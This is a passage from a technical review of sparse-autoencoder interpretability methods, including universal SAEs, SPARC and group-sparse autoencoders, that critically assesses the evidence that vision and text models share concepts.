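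The appendix describes two training choices that affect the balance between models. Standardising each model's activations stops a model with large activations from dominating the summed error. The sum of absolute differences replaced the usual squared error because it improved training and made the latents easier to interpret.

### Predicting one model from another

The first measurement is cross-reconstruction, for which Thasarathan and colleagues report these values of R²:

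| Latents computed from | SigLIP reconstructed | DINOv2 reconstructed | ViT reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Each model is reconstructed best from its own latents, though slightly less well than with a separate SAE, which reaches about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two. Latents from another model recover between 42% and 58% of what a model's own latents explain. Most of DINOv2's apparent advantage in being reconstructed from other models' latents disappears in these relative terms, because it is also the easiest to reconstruct from its own.

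The positive values off the diagonal show that the models' activations carry common information. Thasarathan and colleagues take them as a sign of shared, probably universal, features. However, training directly rewards cross-reconstruction, and even coarse information, such as whether a patch shows sky or an object, would raise R² above zero, so the values don't measure how finely the models' concepts correspond.

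The size of the effect also depends on the training run. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained a universal SAE on the same three models and on ImageNet. They got an average R² of 0.61 within models and only 0.20 between them, compared with averages of 0.66 and 0.33 from the table above. Thasarathan and colleagues mention that training becomes sensitive to its settings as the number of models grows, which may explain some of the difference.

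Zhu and Luo object that a universal SAE aligns only the numbering of the latents, since each concept remains a different vector in each model. Their own method gives all the models one shared set of decoder directions and each model a private set as well. They compare an R² of 0.54 for the shared part with the universal SAE's 0.20, but the comparison is unfair because the 0.54 comes from reconstructing each model's activations from its own latents, and the 0.20 from reconstructing them from another model's. A common direction is also not a stricter test of a common concept when the models were trained separately.

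Another of their experiments gives better evidence of what the models have in common. They trained a single linear layer to match the three models' representations of the same image. It ranked the right image first 96% of the time when given the models' activations, and 91% when given the universal SAE's reconstructions. So the models share a good deal of information about each image before any dictionary is trained, and the universal SAE preserves most of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the models divide that information into the same concepts.

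R² also counts all variance equally, whether or not the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) adds a functional check. The researchers trained a universal SAE on two small image classifiers that differed in how evenly the training data had been spread across many computers. They computed latents from one classifier, decoded them into the other's activations, and passed the result to that classifier's final layer. They conclude that the two classifiers share most of their features. The test is lenient because there were only ten classes, and latents that encoded only the class would pass.

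### Firing entropy and co-firing

The next measurements concern individual latents. Thasarathan and colleagues say that a latent fires when its value exceeds a threshold, and they count how many patches it fires on in each model. If pᵢ is model i's share of the total, the firing entropy is

FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3.

A latent's normalized entropy is 1 if it fires equally often in all three models and 0 if it fires in only one. Over 1,000 latents, about a sixth of the dictionary, have the maximum entropy. There is another peak near 0.6, close to the value of log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, expected for a latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third. Very few latents score below 0.2.

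Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that most concepts are shared. Firing entropy is weak evidence for this, because it compares only the total number of times a latent fires in each model. A latent that fires on 100 patches in each model scores 1 even if the three sets of patches have nothing in common. The score can also stay high when the totals differ, since a latent that fires twice as often in one model as in each of the others still scores 0.95. The update rule would also tend to make low scores rare.

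The co-fire proportion is a better measure. A latent co-fires when it fires on the same patch in all three models, and its co-fire proportion for a given model is the number of co-fires divided by the number of times it fires in that model. Thasarathan and colleagues averaged this proportion over the 1,000 latents that contribute most to reconstruction and got 0.344 for SigLIP, 0.326 for the ViT and 0.266 for DINOv2. About 100 of these latents co-fire more than half the time.

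These proportions are far above chance for a sparse latent. If a latent fired independently on 1% of patches in each model, its co-fire proportion would be 0.0001. But even among the most important latents, when one model activates a latent, the other two usually don't both activate it. The method also does much worse when text is included. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trained it on DINO and on CLIP's vision and text encoders, and only 45.3% of latents were ever active in all three streams.

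The proportion of firings that are co-fires can't show which pairs of models share more concepts, because every co-fire involves all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2, since DINOv2 has the lowest proportion. But a latent's number of co-fires is the same for all three models, so its proportions differ only because it fires a different number of times in each. Suppose a latent fires on 100 patches in SigLIP, 100 in the ViT and 130 in DINOv2, and co-fires on 34. The proportions are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.26, very close to the published averages, yet the latent might fire in both SigLIP and the ViT on only those 34 patches. To compare pairs of models, we would need to count co-fires for each pair.

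### Are the most important concepts the most universal?

Thasarathan and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the reconstruction:

Energy(k) = ‖E[zₖ] dₖ‖²,

where E[zₖ] is the latent's average activation over all patches, including those where it is zero, and dₖ is its decoder direction. Energy correlates with the number of co-fires at 0.63 across all latents, and at 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

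Firing frequency alone could produce much of this correlation. A latent that fires often has a higher average activation, and therefore more energy, and it also has more chances to co-fire. Suppose every latent in a set fires at strength 1, has a decoder direction of length 1, and co-fires on 30% of the patches where it fires. A latent that fires on 1% of patches has an energy of 0.0001 and co-fires on 0.3% of patches. One that fires on 4% has an energy of 0.0016 and co-fires on 1.2%. In this set, energy always rises with the number of co-fires, even though every latent is equally universal.

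Real latents vary in strength and in how reliably they co-fire, which would make the relationship imperfect, as it is in the actual data. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 0.63 or the 0.89 universality explains. Correlating energy with the co-fire proportion or comparing latents that fire equally often would be more informative. An even simpler check is whether the other 5,144 latents have a lower average co-fire proportion than the top 1,000, which average 0.31.

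### What the latents respond to

Thasarathan and colleagues illustrate the universal concepts with eight of the 100 highest-energy latents. Some respond to colours such as yellow and blue. Others respond to thin, wiry objects, the background behind a bird, or bolts, whether metal or rubber. One responds to dogs' faces except for the eyes, and another to the faces of animals in a group. These concepts are too specific to be explained by a coarse distinction between sky and object.

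The latents also work on pictures unlike those in ImageNet. When Thasarathan and colleagues applied the dictionary to close-ups of textures and to celebrity portraits, R² for DINOv2 fell only from 0.77 to 0.69 on the textures and 0.75 on the portraits. R² for the ViT fell further, from 0.59 to about 0.45 on both. A latent for animal jaws also fired on human jaws.

Thasarathan and colleagues looked for concepts unique to one model by finding latents with low firing entropy. The latents they found only in DINOv2 are mostly spatial. Some follow lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and others fire on scenes tilted to the left or right, on slopes in the background, or on the top faces of boxes. They connect this with DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image and the ability to predict hidden patches. Zhu and Luo, using a different method, also describe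 DINOv2's private concepts as geometric and spatial.

SigLIP's unique latents often combine a thing with its written form. Thasarathan and colleagues show on their project page that one fires on star shapes and the word "star", while another responds to musical instruments and printed notes. This is consistent with SigLIP's training to match pictures with text, even though the universal SAE received no activations from its text encoder.

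These examples are plausible, and two methods agree about DINOv2. But low entropy shows only that the other models' encoding maps don't activate the latent. The crosscoder experiments found model-specific latents for concepts that both models had, and the same could happen here. Training a linear classifier to detect converging lines from the activations of SigLIP and the ViT would test this directly. If it succeeded, those models would have the concept too, and the dictionary would just lack a shared latent for it.

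### Coordinated activation maximization

Photographs that activate a latent always contain other things as well. Activation maximization avoids this by starting from an artificial image and adjusting it step by step to make one part of a network respond as strongly as possible. Thasarathan and colleagues do this for the same latent in every model. For model i and latent k, they look for the image x that maximises

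zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x),

where zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the latent's value computed from model i alone. R(x) penalises unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They optimise one image per model independently, and then compare the images.

For many latents, the images from all three models are recognisably alike, showing curves, crosses, keypads or objects seen from above. However, simple patterns tend to be much larger in DINOv2's images than in the other models'. For a latent that highlights brown grass in photographs, some models' images also contain birds.

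The bird example shows why it helps to optimise a separate image for each model as well as count co-fires. If birds often appear on brown grass in the training photographs, a latent that depends on grass in one model and on grass and birds in another will co-fire on most of the same patches. The co-fire count will miss the difference, but the optimised images show it. The published images are a small selection, so we can't tell from them how many of the 6,144 latents have this kind of mismatch.

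### Universal against independent dictionaries

The most direct evidence on whether joint training reveals or creates shared concepts comes from a comparison with ordinary SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model and used the Hungarian algorithm to match its decoder directions with the universal SAE's directions for that model. The two sets can be compared directly because they lie in the same activation space. Their baseline was random vectors with the same mean and variance as the separate SAE's dictionary.

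| Model | Latents matched with cosine above 0.5 | Average cosine, all latents | Average cosine, top 1,000 co-firing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random baseline | 0% | 0.13 | |

(For all latents they give the area under the curve of matches at each threshold from 0 to 1. It equals the average cosine if no matched pair has a negative one.)

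Between 62% and 77% of the universal latents have no good match in the separate dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues think universal training finds concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own SAE. They argue that the joint objective favours fundamental concepts that every model represents well, while a separate SAE learns anything that helps reconstruct its one model's activations.

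The alternative explanation is that joint training created the unmatched latents. For example, an encoding map could combine a model's separate directions for ears, fur and snouts into one latent for dogs. The latent's decoder direction would then be a mixture of those directions, which a separate SAE trained on that model would probably not learn.

Some of these mixtures could count as matches. If a direction combines n perpendicular directions equally, its cosine with each is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The dog latent's cosine with the separate latent for ears would therefore pass the 0.5 threshold. The share of concepts that survive joint training intact could be lower than the table suggests.

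However, a missing match doesn't show that joint training created the latent. It is fairer to compare DINOv2's 0.36 with the agreement of about 0.5 between seeds in *Archetypal SAE* than with the random baseline of 0.13. Most of the mismatch would probably have appeared if Thasarathan and colleagues had trained a second separate SAE. Without the same comparison for SigLIP and the ViT, we also can't tell whether SigLIP's low score reflects its unusual concepts, as they suggest, or less reproducible SAEs.

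In the last column of the table, the latents that co-fire most are easier to find in separate dictionaries than the rest. DINOv2's average for them is 0.65, well above its average for all latents. This counts against the rival explanation that joint training created the shared latents, because those that co-fire most should then be the hardest to find. At least some of the most widely shared latents therefore seem to correspond to directions that an SAE would learn from DINOv2 alone.

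Firing frequency also complicates this result. A latent can't co-fire often unless it fires often in every model, and frequent latents may be easier to recover in a new training run. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which reappeared in nearly every training run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never reappeared. If the same holds for vision models, the top co-firing latents would match better even if sharing had no effect. To separate the effects of frequency and sharing, we would have to compare these latents with others that fire just as often but rarely co-fire.

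The universal SAE reconstructs DINOv2's activations almost as well as a separate SAE does (0.77 against 0.8), even though most of its latents have no match there. DINOv2's activations therefore allow many dictionaries of similar quality, and joint training may pick one that also suits the other models. In that case, the unmatched latents would be real descriptions of DINOv2, but no more fundamental than the ones a separate SAE learns.

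An experiment could distinguish these cases. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many separately trained SAEs and removed near-duplicates. Researchers could build a similar pool for DINOv2 and search it for the universal latents that had no match in a single separately trained dictionary. If the pool contained them, DINOv2's activations alone would be enough to produce them. If they never appeared, however many SAEs were pooled, the joint objective would be the more likely source.

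## Does making vision and text encoders use the same latents align their concepts?

A universal SAE selects latents separately for each stream, and when one of the streams was text, fewer than half the latents were ever active in every stream. SPARC, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, makes every stream use the same latents for the same input, so the streams share a common numbering of latents. To find out whether this also aligns their concepts, we need to know what each stream can do when its latents are selected separately.

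### How SPARC imposes a common support

Each stream has its own encoding map, which gives every latent a score. Global TopK adds up each latent's scores across all streams and selects the k latents with the highest sums. In every stream, a selected latent takes that stream's own score as its value, or zero if the score is negative, and all other latents are zero. In the comparison condition, Local TopK, each stream separately selects the k latents with the highest scores in that stream.

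Suppose k is 2, and the input is a photograph of a dog lying on grass with the caption "a sleeping dog":

| Latent | DINO score | CLIP image score | CLIP text score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Grass | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Sleeping | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |

The text stream alone would select "dog" and "sleeping". Because of the two image streams, Global TopK selects "dog" and "grass" instead. The text stream therefore loses "sleeping", its second strongest latent, and gains "grass", which is weak there. If the text score for "grass" were −0.5, Global TopK would still select it, but its value in the text stream would be zero. Global TopK therefore guarantees that all streams share the same selected latents, but each latent fires only in the streams where its score is positive.

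The other part of SPARC is a cross-reconstruction loss. The total loss is

L = Σₛ E(s→s) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ E(s→t),

where E(s→t) is the squared error in reconstructing stream t from the latents of stream s, divided by the squared length of t's activation vector. The main experiments use λ = 1. In the example, DINO's decoder directions receive the caption's latents with grass at only 0.5, so training pushes the text encoding map to score grass higher. The caption doesn't mention grass, but this is no obstacle. The photograph has already selected the latent, so the text stream can lower the error by always giving it a value close to its usual strength.

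### The Open Images experiment

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on about 1.7 million labelled photographs from Open Images and their captions. The streams were DINOv2, CLIP's vision encoder and CLIP's text encoder, each producing one vector per image or caption. The dictionary had 8,192 latents, and k was 64.

The concept comparison counts the labels on the 50 test samples that activate a latent most strongly in each stream. It then scores each pair of streams with a generalised Jaccard similarity, which takes the smaller and larger of the two counts for each label and divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If a latent's top samples include 40 dogs and 10 cats in one stream, and 30 dogs and 20 cats in another, the score is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67. The reported figure is the average over all latents and all pairs of streams.

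Requiring exact label matches can be too strict. One latent responds to both tigers and leopards, and if it responded more strongly to tigers in one stream and to leopards in another, that would count as a mismatch. Open Images arranges its labels in a hierarchy, so Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the labels merged at different levels, up to the root, where everything counts as "Entity".

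| Training | Latents active in all three streams | Jaccard, exact labels | Jaccard, root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK, with cross-reconstruction | 84.4% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Global TopK, without | 98.2% | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Local TopK, with cross-reconstruction | 43.6% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Local TopK, without | 85.7% | 0.17 | 0.35 |

A universal SAE scored 0.22 on exact labels. With Local TopK and cross-reconstruction, 45% of latents never fired in the text stream. With the full method, 84.4% of latents fired in all three streams and the other 15.6% fired in none.

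### What the 0.80 measures

At the root, every label is the same, so a latent's concept can't affect its score. Yet the scores for Global and Local TopK with cross-reconstruction differ by 0.49 there, compared with 0.54 on exact labels. About nine tenths of SPARC's advantage on this measure is therefore present even when the labels don't distinguish between concepts. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues explain that the score falls whenever two streams have different total counts, even if their samples belong to the same class.

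Dead latents account for part of the difference. With Local TopK and cross-reconstruction, both streams are active in only about 60% of the latent-and-pair combinations being averaged. If the others score zero, the average among active combinations is about 0.43, against 0.95 for the full method. The gap is still large, but the ratio is about 2.2 to one rather than three to one.

A more serious problem is that the shared selection can make the text latents appear to predict the image even when their scores don't depend on the caption. Suppose the text encoding map gives every latent a score of 3, whatever the caption. This adds the same amount to every sum, so the image streams alone determine which latents are selected. For the dog on grass, the text stream's latents are then "dog" at 3 and "grass" at 3. If DINO's activation vector is exactly 3 times its dog direction plus 4 times its grass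 direction, and the directions are perpendicular with length 1, then reconstructing it from the text latents gives a squared error of 1 out of a squared length of 25, or 4%.

The label counts would also agree. The dog latent could fire only on samples that the image streams had assigned to it, so its top 50 captions would mostly belong to photographs of dogs. By a rough count, a typical active latent would be selected for about 1,000 of the 113,000 test samples, and each stream would only rank those samples. A latent selected fewer than 50 times would have identical top samples in every stream if all its scores were positive.

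CLIP's text encoder does respond to captions, so this is an extreme case. But we can't tell from a Jaccard score of 0.80 how far the real text stream is from it. The result without cross-reconstruction adds to the doubt, because the score is still 0.73 even though no term in the loss trains the latents of one stream to predict another stream.

### What remains when each stream encodes alone

This criticism applies only if the streams also selected latents together at test time. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues don't state which procedure they used, but the results suggest it varied. With the full method, no latent was active in some streams and dead in others, as we would expect from joint selection. The Jaccard scores are based on the same activations, and the formula for cross-reconstruction also uses latents that Global TopK has already selected, so these results probably come from joint selection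 too.

The retrieval results are almost certainly single-source, meaning that each stream was encoded separately. In this test, a search starts from a sample's latents in one stream and ranks every test sample by how similar its latents are in another stream. Recall is the share of searches in which the true partner ranks first. If partners had been encoded together, they would have shared the same 64 selected latents and been easy to match. But with Global TopK and no cross-reconstruction, recall from CLIP's image latents to captions was only 1% on Open Images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also searched with outside photographs that had no captions to encode.

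| Training | Open Images, CLIP image to DINO | Open Images, CLIP image to text | COCO, CLIP image to text | COCO, DINO to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK, with cross-reconstruction | 35.2% | 3.4% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| Global TopK, without | 7.8% | 1.0% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Local TopK, with cross-reconstruction | 36.6% | 1.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |
| Local TopK, without | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Separate dictionaries were trained for COCO, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. Its 5,000 validation images make the search much easier than on Open Images, where even CLIP's original vectors retrieve the right caption only 9.8% of the time.

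The methods rank differently on retrieval than on the Jaccard score. Between CLIP's vision encoder and DINO, Local TopK with cross-reconstruction retrieves slightly better than the full method, although its Jaccard score is 0.26 and the full method's is 0.80. Removing cross-reconstruction from Global TopK barely changes the Jaccard score but cuts recall between these two encoders by more than three quarters. Matching the image streams therefore depends mostly on cross-reconstruction. For images and text, forced sharing during training also helps, tripling recall on Open Images and raising it by about five percentage points on COCO.

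The 34.7% from DINO to text is the most impressive figure because DINOv2's training used no text. Its activations contain much of what captions describe, in a form that a sparse code can match to the right caption. But retrieval compares whole sets of latents, so it can succeed even if many individual latents represent different concepts in the two streams.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested the effect of joint selection directly. They retrained SPARC on four language models of about a billion parameters each, and measured R² both when all four models selected the latents and when one model selected them alone:

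| Selection | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| One model alone | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

When each model selects latents alone, three of the models lose little reconstruction quality, but Gemma's reconstruction collapses. Gemma selects from only about a quarter of the dictionary, while the others use most of it. Joint selection hides this difference. SPARC also has the highest correlations between the models' activation strengths when all the models select latents together, but not when each selects alone.

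Forced sharing doesn't have to cause this problem. Ognev and colleagues built a version that rescales each model's scores before summing them, so that no model with large scores dominates. Half the time during training, it selects latents using only one randomly chosen model's scores. Mean R² was 0.80 whether latents were selected using the summed scores or a single model's, close to the 0.83 of separate SAEs. However, all four models were given the same text, whereas a caption gives its text encoder much less information about which latents would be selected for the photograph.

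### Finding objects in DINO from a word

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also used the shared latents to locate objects. They gave CLIP's text encoder a class name, such as "cat", and gave DINO a photograph. They took the dot product of the two sets of latents to measure how well the word and picture match. They used gradients to find which parts of the photograph raise this number, and thresholded the resulting heatmap to get a region. They scored the regions by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area covered by either.

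On COCO photographs, this method scored 0.143 through DINO with Global TopK. The same method scored 0.157 with CLIP's original image and text vectors, and a specialised object detector scored 0.305. DINO comes close to CLIP at a task that requires text, even though it has no text encoder.

It isn't clear whether the class name helped to select the image's latents in the Global TopK version. But the Local TopK version, in which the word and photograph select their latents separately, scored 0.129, so most of the result doesn't depend on a shared selection. Another version skipped the text and added up the latents that often fired for the target class, scoring 0.137 under Global TopK and 0.136 under Local TopK with DINO.

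These scores don't show how much the heatmap depends on the word. In a bedroom scene, SPARC produced nearly the same map for "wall", "lamps" and "pillows", centred on the bed each time. In another scene, it highlighted a dog for "grass". CLIP's own similarity map shifted to the right area in both scenes. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object would get a fair score on COCO without using the word at all, especially as the test excludes small objects. Repeating the test with the name of an absent class would show how much of the 0.143 comes from the text.

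### Text encoders that never saw images

CLIP's text encoder learned to match text with photographs, so it is hardly surprising that it shares information with vision encoders. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore extended SPARC to ten streams. Five were vision encoders, from CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and two image classifiers, a supervised ViT and Swin. The other five were text encoders, from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and three models trained without images, E5, GTE and Qwen.

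The following R² values show how well each text encoder's latents predict four of the vision encoders:

| Vision encoder reconstructed | CLIP text | SigLIP text | E5 | GTE | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Global TopK | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| CLIP, Local TopK | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP, Global TopK | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| SigLIP, Local TopK | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
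| DINOv2, Global TopK | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ViT, Global TopK | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Text encoders trained without images do about as well as those trained with them. They are slightly ahead under Global TopK, but that method probably selects latents using all ten streams, so some of the predictive information may come from the vision encoders. The Local TopK rows are better evidence, and in them Qwen's latents predict CLIP's image vectors almost as well as the latents from CLIP's text encoder do.

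CLIP's text encoder seems to gain little here from its training on images. One explanation is that text-only models organise the content of captions in a similar way to how vision encoders organise the content of images. A simpler one is that any good text encoder retains the caption's words, and SPARC then learns from the paired data which visual features usually accompany them. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because SPARC trained every stream on the same image-caption pairs.

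Local TopK failed for some vision encoders in this experiment. For DINOv2, reconstructing activations from the text encoders' latents gave an R² between −7 and −14, but R² was also negative (−0.41) from DINOv2's own latents, so the low values don't show that text and DINOv2 have nothing in common. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues conclude that ten streams need Global TopK to avoid such failures. But in a smaller test on DINOv2, Swin and ViT, Global TopK gave Swin an R² of −1.57 even from Swin's own latents. The loss divides each error by the activation's squared length, while R² divides it by the variance. If Swin's vectors are long but vary little, a low training loss could still come with a very negative R².

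Among text-only models, forcing the streams to share latents was unnecessary. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained on just E5, GTE and Qwen, Local TopK gave a higher R² than Global TopK for every source-target pair. Predictions from one model to another scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These text encoders all receive the same caption, so each could select useful latents on its own.

### Why the universal SAE does worse here

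The universal SAE's Jaccard score of 0.22 can be consistent with the widespread sharing that Thasarathan and colleagues reported, because the two measures are very different. Firing entropy stays high even for a latent that fires twice as often in one model as in each of the other two. If that latent fires on 40 samples in one stream and 20 in another, with one label per sample, its Jaccard score can't exceed 0.5.

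The activations also differ, since Thasarathan and colleagues used standardised patch vectors, whereas Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used one vector per image or caption. Text is not the only cause of the lower scores. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained a universal SAE on three vision models (DINOv2, Swin and ViT), it reconstructed DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own latents with an R² of 0.18, compared with 0.77 in the original work. They used the official code but changed how it loaded data. If that change omitted the standardisation, models with large activations could have dominated the loss.

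The two methods probably also received unequal amounts of training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues gave both 50 passes through the data, but a universal SAE updates only one stream at each step. With three streams, each stream therefore receives about a third as many updates as in SPARC. With ten streams, it receives about a tenth as many.

For CLIP alone, the R² values were:

| Reconstruction | SPARC, Global TopK | SPARC, Local TopK | Universal SAE |
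|---|---|---|---|
| Image from image | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Image from text | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Text from image | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Text from text | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Global TopK is best at predicting across modalities, but if the streams selected latents jointly, the target influenced which latents were used to reconstruct it. Even a small influence could matter, because a choice of 64 latents from 8,192 can carry more than 500 bits of information. Of the two methods that encode from a single source, the universal SAE is clearly better at predicting across modalities. For SigLIP, it even beats Global TopK at predicting images from text, by 0.50 to 0.39.

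The universal SAE's results in the ten-stream experiment are too strange to use. R² for E5 is 0.794 from its own latents and 0.790 from DINOv2's, so the reconstruction barely depends on the input. A constant reconstruction can't have an R² above zero if the baseline is the mean vector, which suggests that the calculation used a different baseline. SPARC was evaluated with the same measure, so its absolute values may be affected too. Comparisons between text encoders predicting the same vision encoder, as in the earlier table, are safer because they share a baseline.

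Ognev and colleagues found that the universal SAE had a mean R² of 0.76 on their language models, compared with 0.73 for SPARC with joint selection and 0.61 for SPARC without it. SPARC's scores also relied on knowing the true length of each activation vector. They fell to 0.64 and 0.49 with one fixed scale per model, which is all that would be available in practice.

### The cost of forced sharing

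SPARC reconstructs each stream less accurately because the stream can't always use the latents that suit it best. Across different dictionary sizes and values of k, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found that Global TopK raised the normalised self-reconstruction error by 0.03 to 0.06 and lowered the cross-reconstruction error by 0.04 to 0.16. They consider this a favourable trade-off, but whether it is depends on the purpose of the dictionary and on whether cross-reconstruction still improves when only one stream is available.

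Individual latents also became less useful for recognising labelled concepts. For each of 432 labels, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues looked for the single latent whose firing best predicted whether the label applied. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and lower is better. The full method had the worst average loss in all three streams. In the text stream, its loss was 0.565, compared with 0.490 for Local TopK without cross-reconstruction, so over a third of the improvement over guessing disappeared. Global TopK alone scored 0.494, so cross-reconstruction caused most of the decline. The text latents may have become better at predicting images by recording less of what the caption states.

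Labels can also make the latents seem clearer than they are. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measure label purity as the share of a latent's top 50 samples that belong to its most common class, and name the latent after that class if purity exceeds 0.3, so 16 samples out of 50 are enough. More than 500 latents get the label "person" and nearly 300 get "car", and some of them fire on samples that contain neither. People and cars are so common in photographs that a latent for streets or clothing could easily get one of these labels.

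A partly private dictionary could reduce these problems. *MP-MNCA* (2026) applies SPARC to tissue samples, with gene activity and tissue appearance as separate streams. Gene activity predicts appearance well, with a normalised error of 0.04 to 0.21, but appearance predicts gene activity poorly, with an error of 0.89 to 0.96. Forced sharing makes gene patterns with no visible counterpart compete for latents with patterns that both streams contain. The modified method reserves half the dictionary and half the active latents for private use, so each stream still has k active latents in total.

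*MP-MNCA* treats images and captions as symmetric views that don't need this change. But the sleeping dog example shows that a caption can emphasise something the image streams barely represent. With private latents, the text stream could keep "sleeping" without also having to represent grass.

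## Can a training penalty join the image and text halves of a dictionary?

SPARC gives each stream its own encoding map. In the joint space of CLIP or SigLIP, a single ordinary SAE can process both images and captions, with one shared encoding map and one decoder direction per latent. Most of its latents still respond mainly to one modality, so a latent that responds to dogs in photographs may respond little to dogs in captions.

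### How an ordinary SAE divides the joint space

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 COCO image and caption vectors from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They gave every latent a modality score, its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. The score runs from 0 for a latent that fires only on captions to 1 for one that fires only on images. All four models show a modality split, with scores clustered near 0 and 1. When the researchers weighted the latents by average activation, almost none of the weight fell in the middle of the range.

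The split isn't an artifact of a single training run. For SigLIP 2, dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.16 after matching, but the 512 most active latents, which account for about 99% of all activation, reached 0.92. The most active latents also changed little when Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image.

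The modality gap explains part of this. Papadimitriou and colleagues compute the reconstruction as zD, with no constant offset, so the latents have to supply the average difference between images and captions. Some of the most active latents therefore have to be specific to one modality. Consistent with this, the directions that perfectly separate images from captions tend to belong to very active latents.

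However, many other single-modality latents have directions that barely separate images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's selection step. Suppose a latent's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for images and on 0.5 for captions. The best cut-off would tell images from captions only 60% of the time. But if a score must exceed 3 to be kept by TopK, 0.62% of captions pass and only 0.135% of images do. Captions then account for 82% of the latent's firings, so it can look text-specific even though its direction is nearly neutral.

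Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that single-modality latents still connect images with text because they work in pairs. Their Bridge Score for latents i and j is

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) zⱼ(caption)] × (dᵢ · dⱼ),

where the average runs over matched image-caption pairs and dᵢ · dⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. Suppose an image latent for surfboards fires at 2 on a photograph, a text latent for surfing fires at 3 on its caption, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This example contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the average. In the real dictionaries, one image latent often has high scores with a whole cluster of text latents. The surfboard latent, for instance, connects to several related descriptions.

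Adding up Bᵢⱼ over all pairs of latents gives the average dot product between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption. The Bridge Score therefore divides that similarity among pairs of latents, but it doesn't isolate what makes the right caption a better match than a wrong one. Two latents that fire on nearly every image and caption will have a high score if their directions are similar, even though they would add just as much to the similarity of a mismatched pair.

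### Group-sparse autoencoders

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent the split during training. They encode an image and its caption separately, giving latents z and w, and add an alignment penalty to the two reconstruction errors:

λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²).

With only two latents, its effect is easy to see:

| Image latents | Caption latents | Group-sparse penalty | L1 penalty |
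|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 6 |

An L1 penalty is the same whether or not the image and caption use the same latent, but the group-sparse penalty is lower when they do. If the image activates a latent at 3, activating it at 0.1 for the caption adds less than 0.002 to the group-sparse penalty, while activating an unused latent at 0.1 adds 0.1. The joined decoder length in crosscoders favours sharing for the same reason.

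The penalty also falls when activations shrink, so too strong a penalty turns latents off. Kaushik and colleagues tried four values of λ and chose 0.05, the largest that still kept an average of 32 latents active, the number TopK allows.

They also hide a random 20% of the latents at each training step, before TopK makes its selection. If the caption's usual latent for dogs is hidden, the caption has to use another, which may be the one images use. Hiding latents also gives rarely used ones a chance to be trained. They hide the same latents for an image and its caption. With independent masks, a latent the two shared would be available to only one of them 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), which would work against sharing.

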